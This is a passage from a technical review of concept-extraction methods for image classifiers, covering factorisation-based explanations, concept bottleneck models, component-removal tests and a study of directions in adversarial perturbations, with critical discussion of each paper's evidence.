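An intervention directly tests whether the network uses a component. Researchers change the amount of that component in a layer's activations, run the remaining layers and record how the output changes. If the output stays the same, the later layers probably do not use it, at least for the images tested.

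A change in the output is hard to interpret because a component with a large effect may still be a blend of several concepts. Just before the final classifier, moving the activations along a class's own weights raises that class's score more than any other step of the same size, and those weights mix everything that counts as evidence for the class.

### Fitting the predictions as well

*FACE* keeps NMF but requires the factorisation to match the network's predictions as well as its activations. It minimises

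½‖A − WM‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q),

where p lists the class probabilities that the network computes from the real activations and q lists those it computes from WM. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ. If the network is certain of a class, a divergence of 0.22 means that the rebuilt activations lower its probability to 80 per cent. The number λ sets the weight of this term relative to reconstruction.

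The researchers compared *FACE* with ICE and CRAFT on two convolutional networks, using 25 components per class and only images the network classified correctly. The table gives the results for ResNet34. COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls as the researchers remove components in order of importance. Higher is better for this score, which can reach about 0.96, while lower is better in the other two columns.

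| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
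| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

Reconstruction error is evidently a poor guide to how well the rebuilt activations preserve the information the classifier uses. ICE has the smallest reconstruction error on all three collections but never the best agreement with the original predictions, although its errors may not be strictly comparable because it normally factorises single positions rather than pooled crops. For COCO's "train" class, the network classified only 40 per cent of the images correctly from CRAFT's rebuilt activations, compared with all of them from *FACE*'s.

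It is less clear that the added term is responsible for the agreement. When the researchers varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A term with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically absent, so the term made no visible difference to the agreement at 10⁻⁵, the value they used for ImageNet in other tests. Larger weights made the agreement worse, and the divergence reached 1.74 at λ = 100,000. If the algorithm always found the best solution, increasing the term's weight could never reduce the agreement, so the algorithm must have been stopping at poor solutions.

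The starting values had a much larger effect. For ImageNet's "golf ball" class, replacing random starting values with ones calculated from the activations lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. Across both networks, *FACE* rebuilt the activations more closely than CRAFT in four of six comparisons. CRAFT's plain NMF minimises only the reconstruction error, so it should rebuild the activations at least as closely as a method that must also match predictions. Some of *FACE*'s advantage over CRAFT therefore probably comes from how it prepares the data or searches for a solution.

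Using 25 fixed directions per class was enough to keep the predicted labels right, but these directions may not be 25 concepts. The researchers used the Gini index to measure how unequally importance is distributed over the components. The index is 0 if all 25 matter equally and 0.96 if only one matters. On COCO it averaged 0.947, so a single component must hold, on average, at least 84 per cent of the importance.

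Such a component may lie close to the class's weight vector, and would then detect zebras rather than stripes. *SALVE* (2025) found a similar pattern with a sparse autoencoder on ResNet18. Each class had one dominant component on a small set of ImageNet classes, but classes shared more components on a dataset with 100 classes. Nobody has tested whether people find *FACE*'s components easier to understand than those of plain NMF.

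### Classifying from the components alone

A concept bottleneck model predicts an image's class using only a list of concept amounts. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* turns a trained network into such a model using NMF, with one set of components for all classes. The model computes the cosine similarity between an image's activation vector and every component, then sets low similarities to zero. A new linear classifier predicts the class from the rest.

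| Images | Channels | Components | Active per image | Original accuracy (%) | Bottleneck accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 3,000 | 21 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| Birds | 512 | 200 | 81 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 512 | 1,825 | 51 | 53.7 | 50.9 |

The losses are about 2 to 3 percentage points. Without the step that removes low similarities, accuracy on ImageNet is slightly higher, at 79.6 per cent, but almost all 3,000 components are active for every image. This result is weak evidence that the network uses the components, because 3,000 random directions would probably do about as well. In a layer with 2,048 channels, similarities to 3,000 varied directions generally determine the activation vector except for its length.

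The version with 21 active components per image is a stricter test, and it supports reading "few" as few per image rather than few in total. The researchers set the dictionary size in proportion to the number of classes and found that accuracy rose with more components. On the bird images, they used as many components as species, so some components could stand for whole species instead of parts that species share.

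The researchers also erased parts of images. When they removed the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the picture's similarity to the "saw blade" component fell sharply. This shows that the component responds to the blade, but the original network need not use the component as the bottleneck model does, because the bottleneck model has a new selection step and new final weights.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, inserted a sparse autoencoder into a trained network, so that the later layers received only the rebuilt activations. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3 per cent, even when the autoencoder was at an intermediate layer. Since they did not retrain the later layers, this is better evidence that the components contain what those layers use.

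The dictionary was again large, with 16,384 components at the last layer of ResNet50, eight times the number of channels. Sixteen components were active at each position. The networks were also unusual, because they had no biases and used a different nonlinearity from the ReLU. This design makes each class score an exact sum of the components' contributions, at earlier layers as well as the last.

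### Removing components

If a network relies on a component, removing it should change the prediction. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues removed components from the rebuilt activations of more than 100,000 images, starting with the most important. The class score fell faster when they ranked the components by Sobol index than by TCAV score. This supports using Sobol indices to measure importance, but it is weaker evidence that the network relies on the components, because both rankings use the same ones.

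Accuracy can also fall steeply for reasons unrelated to concepts. In an intermediate layer, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they removed a small group of components that contribute to every decision. They suggest elsewhere that an autoencoder without a constant term may use some always-active components to represent the mean activation. Removing such a component would shift every activation vector and could damage predictions of any class. When they repeated the test without removing the group that contributes to every decision, ranking the other components by their exact contributions still worked better than ranking them by existing importance measures.

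*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a general form of this problem. When a deletion lowers a score, part of the drop may occur because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data.

The size of the drop also depends on how one removes a component. In the earlier four-patch example, eye is (2, 1, 0) and fur is (0, 1, 2). With class weights (1, 0, 2) and the constant −1, a patch with both has the activation vector (2, 2, 2) and a score of 5. One can remove the eye by setting its amount to zero and rebuilding the vector, or by subtracting from the original vector everything that lies along the eye's direction.

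| Method | Remaining vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set the amount of eye to zero | (0, 1, 2) | 3 |
| Subtract the eye's direction | (−0.4, 0.8, 2) | 2.6 |

Subtracting the direction also removes some fur, because the two components overlap, and it leaves a negative value, which a ReLU can't produce. Setting the component's amount to zero and rebuilding the activations avoids both problems here, but only because this factorisation is exact. In a real network, replacing the activations with rebuilt ones changes the score even when no component is removed.

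Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, tried both methods on a ResNet50 with ten NMF components per class. They ranked components by their contribution to the difference between two class scores, such as those for beagle and English foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, they removed two components at a time by subtracting their directions. Removing the highest-ranked components moved the difference further in the predicted direction than removing randomly chosen ones from the same ten. They advise caution about the exact sizes of the effects because the factorisation loses information, but the ranking held up under both methods.

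The examples show a weakness of fitting components to one class. Several of the important beagle components raised the scores for both beagle and foxhound, so their effects partly cancelled, and one component favoured the foxhound. For beagle against Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses less often, more components clearly favoured the beagle. NMF fitted to beagles alone extracts features of beagle images, many of which other dogs share. The features that distinguish a beagle from a foxhound may be a small part of the activations.

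These removals were made just before the final classifier, where their effect follows from the classifier's weights by simple arithmetic. Researchers can learn more from interventions at earlier layers, but they need reliable names for the directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues moved activations along writing directions in a ResNet18 trained on scenes and a ResNet50 trained on videos. Some concepts that seemed irrelevant to a class still raised its score. They suggest three possible explanations. The networks, which were right only 57 and 28 per cent of the time, may really be sensitive to these concepts. The effects may instead be tiny, since the measure counted only whether the score rose or fell, or the directions may have the wrong labels.

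### Components of adversarial perturbations

Mikriukov and colleagues added components instead of removing them. They took these components from adversarial perturbations, which are often imperceptible changes to an image that make a network predict the wrong class. They used five convolutional classifiers and 50 images from each of eight ImageNet classes. Three of their perturbation methods make faint changes across the whole image and steer the prediction towards a chosen class. A fourth adds a visible patch. The change in a layer is the perturbed image's activations minus the clean image's.

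They first used PCA to find how many directions this change occupies. Depending on the network and method, 0.3 to 11.5 per cent of the components accounted for half of the variance, but 7.6 to 58.3 per cent were needed to account for nine tenths. The table gives these percentages as numbers of components for one of the stronger whole-image methods and for the patch.

| Network | Channels | Whole image: 50% of variance | Whole image: 90% | Patch: 50% | Patch: 90% |
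|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 512 | 44 | 272 | 2 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 46 | 272 | 5 | 132 |
| MobileNet | 960 | 36 | 342 | 7 | 172 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 59 | 298 | 6 | 164 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 53 | 487 | 6 | 156 |

Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the change. For the patch, a handful of components holds half of the variance, perhaps because every image received the same kind of patch. But for the whole-image method, it takes dozens of components to reach half of the variance and hundreds to reach 90%. ResNet50's percentages are much lower than ResNet18's, but half of the variance takes 53 components in one and 59 in the other, so most of that difference comes from the number of channels.

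Uneven variance is also common in activations of any kind. Testing whether these changes are unusually concentrated would require comparing them with ordinary activations or with the effect of random noise. A large share of variance doesn't make a direction meaningful either, since the later layers may barely respond to it.

The second experiment tests that response. Mikriukov and colleagues used NMF to split the change in activations into three components, then gradually moved the clean image's activations along one component at a time, going as far along each as the full perturbation had. In every case they show, moving along one or two of the three components raised the network's confidence in the target class and lowered it for the original class, typically enough to change the prediction, though the shift was slower than with the full change. The third component usually raised confidence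 in the original class. PCA components behaved similarly but had weaker effects.

This is more direct evidence than the variance figures, because it shows that a step in a fixed direction can reproduce much of the perturbation's effect. In some of the networks, further convolutions and ReLUs follow the chosen layer, so the result is not just arithmetic on the final weights. But the components came from a change calculated to alter the prediction, and any direction close to that change would share some of its effect, whether or not it represents anything. The experiment compares the components with the full change, but comparing them with steps of the same length in other directions would be more informative.

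Mikriukov and colleagues also had to discard the negative part of the change, because NMF accepts only non-negative values. If a perturbation changes three channels by (3, −2, 1), NMF receives (3, 0, 1). No component can then represent the drop in the second channel, even though that drop may remove evidence for the original class. They suggest that discarding the negative values may explain why one component worked against the perturbation.

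Their third and most striking finding was that different perturbation methods produced components with similar directions for the same target class, although those from the patch were the most distinct. The starting class had little effect. When they compared all 63 components from whole-image perturbations towards "taxi" in ResNet50, about 40 fell into two large groups, which included components from images of vehicles, animals and fruit.

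This consistency suggests that the directions belong to the network and not to one method or image. It is less clear whether they represent concepts such as wheels or windscreens. Any change that makes ResNet50 predict "taxi" must raise the taxi score relative to the other scores, so at the last convolutional layer it must point partly along the taxi weights, whatever the starting image showed. A direction that depends on the target class and hardly on the starting image could therefore be a direction for the class "taxi" rather than for a part such as a wheel.

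The perturbed activations may also be unlike those of ordinary photographs. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the stronger methods reduced the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed activations to nearly 0.2. When Mikriukov and colleagues applied ICE to images of fire trucks perturbed towards "taxi" in ResNet18, they could still recognise a windscreen component, but they could not interpret a new component that appeared. One could compare the perturbation's components with those from ordinary photographs of taxis. A match would mean that the perturbation imitates a real taxi's effect on the activations, while a mismatch would mean that the network's prediction depends on directions that a factorisation of ordinary images would probably miss.
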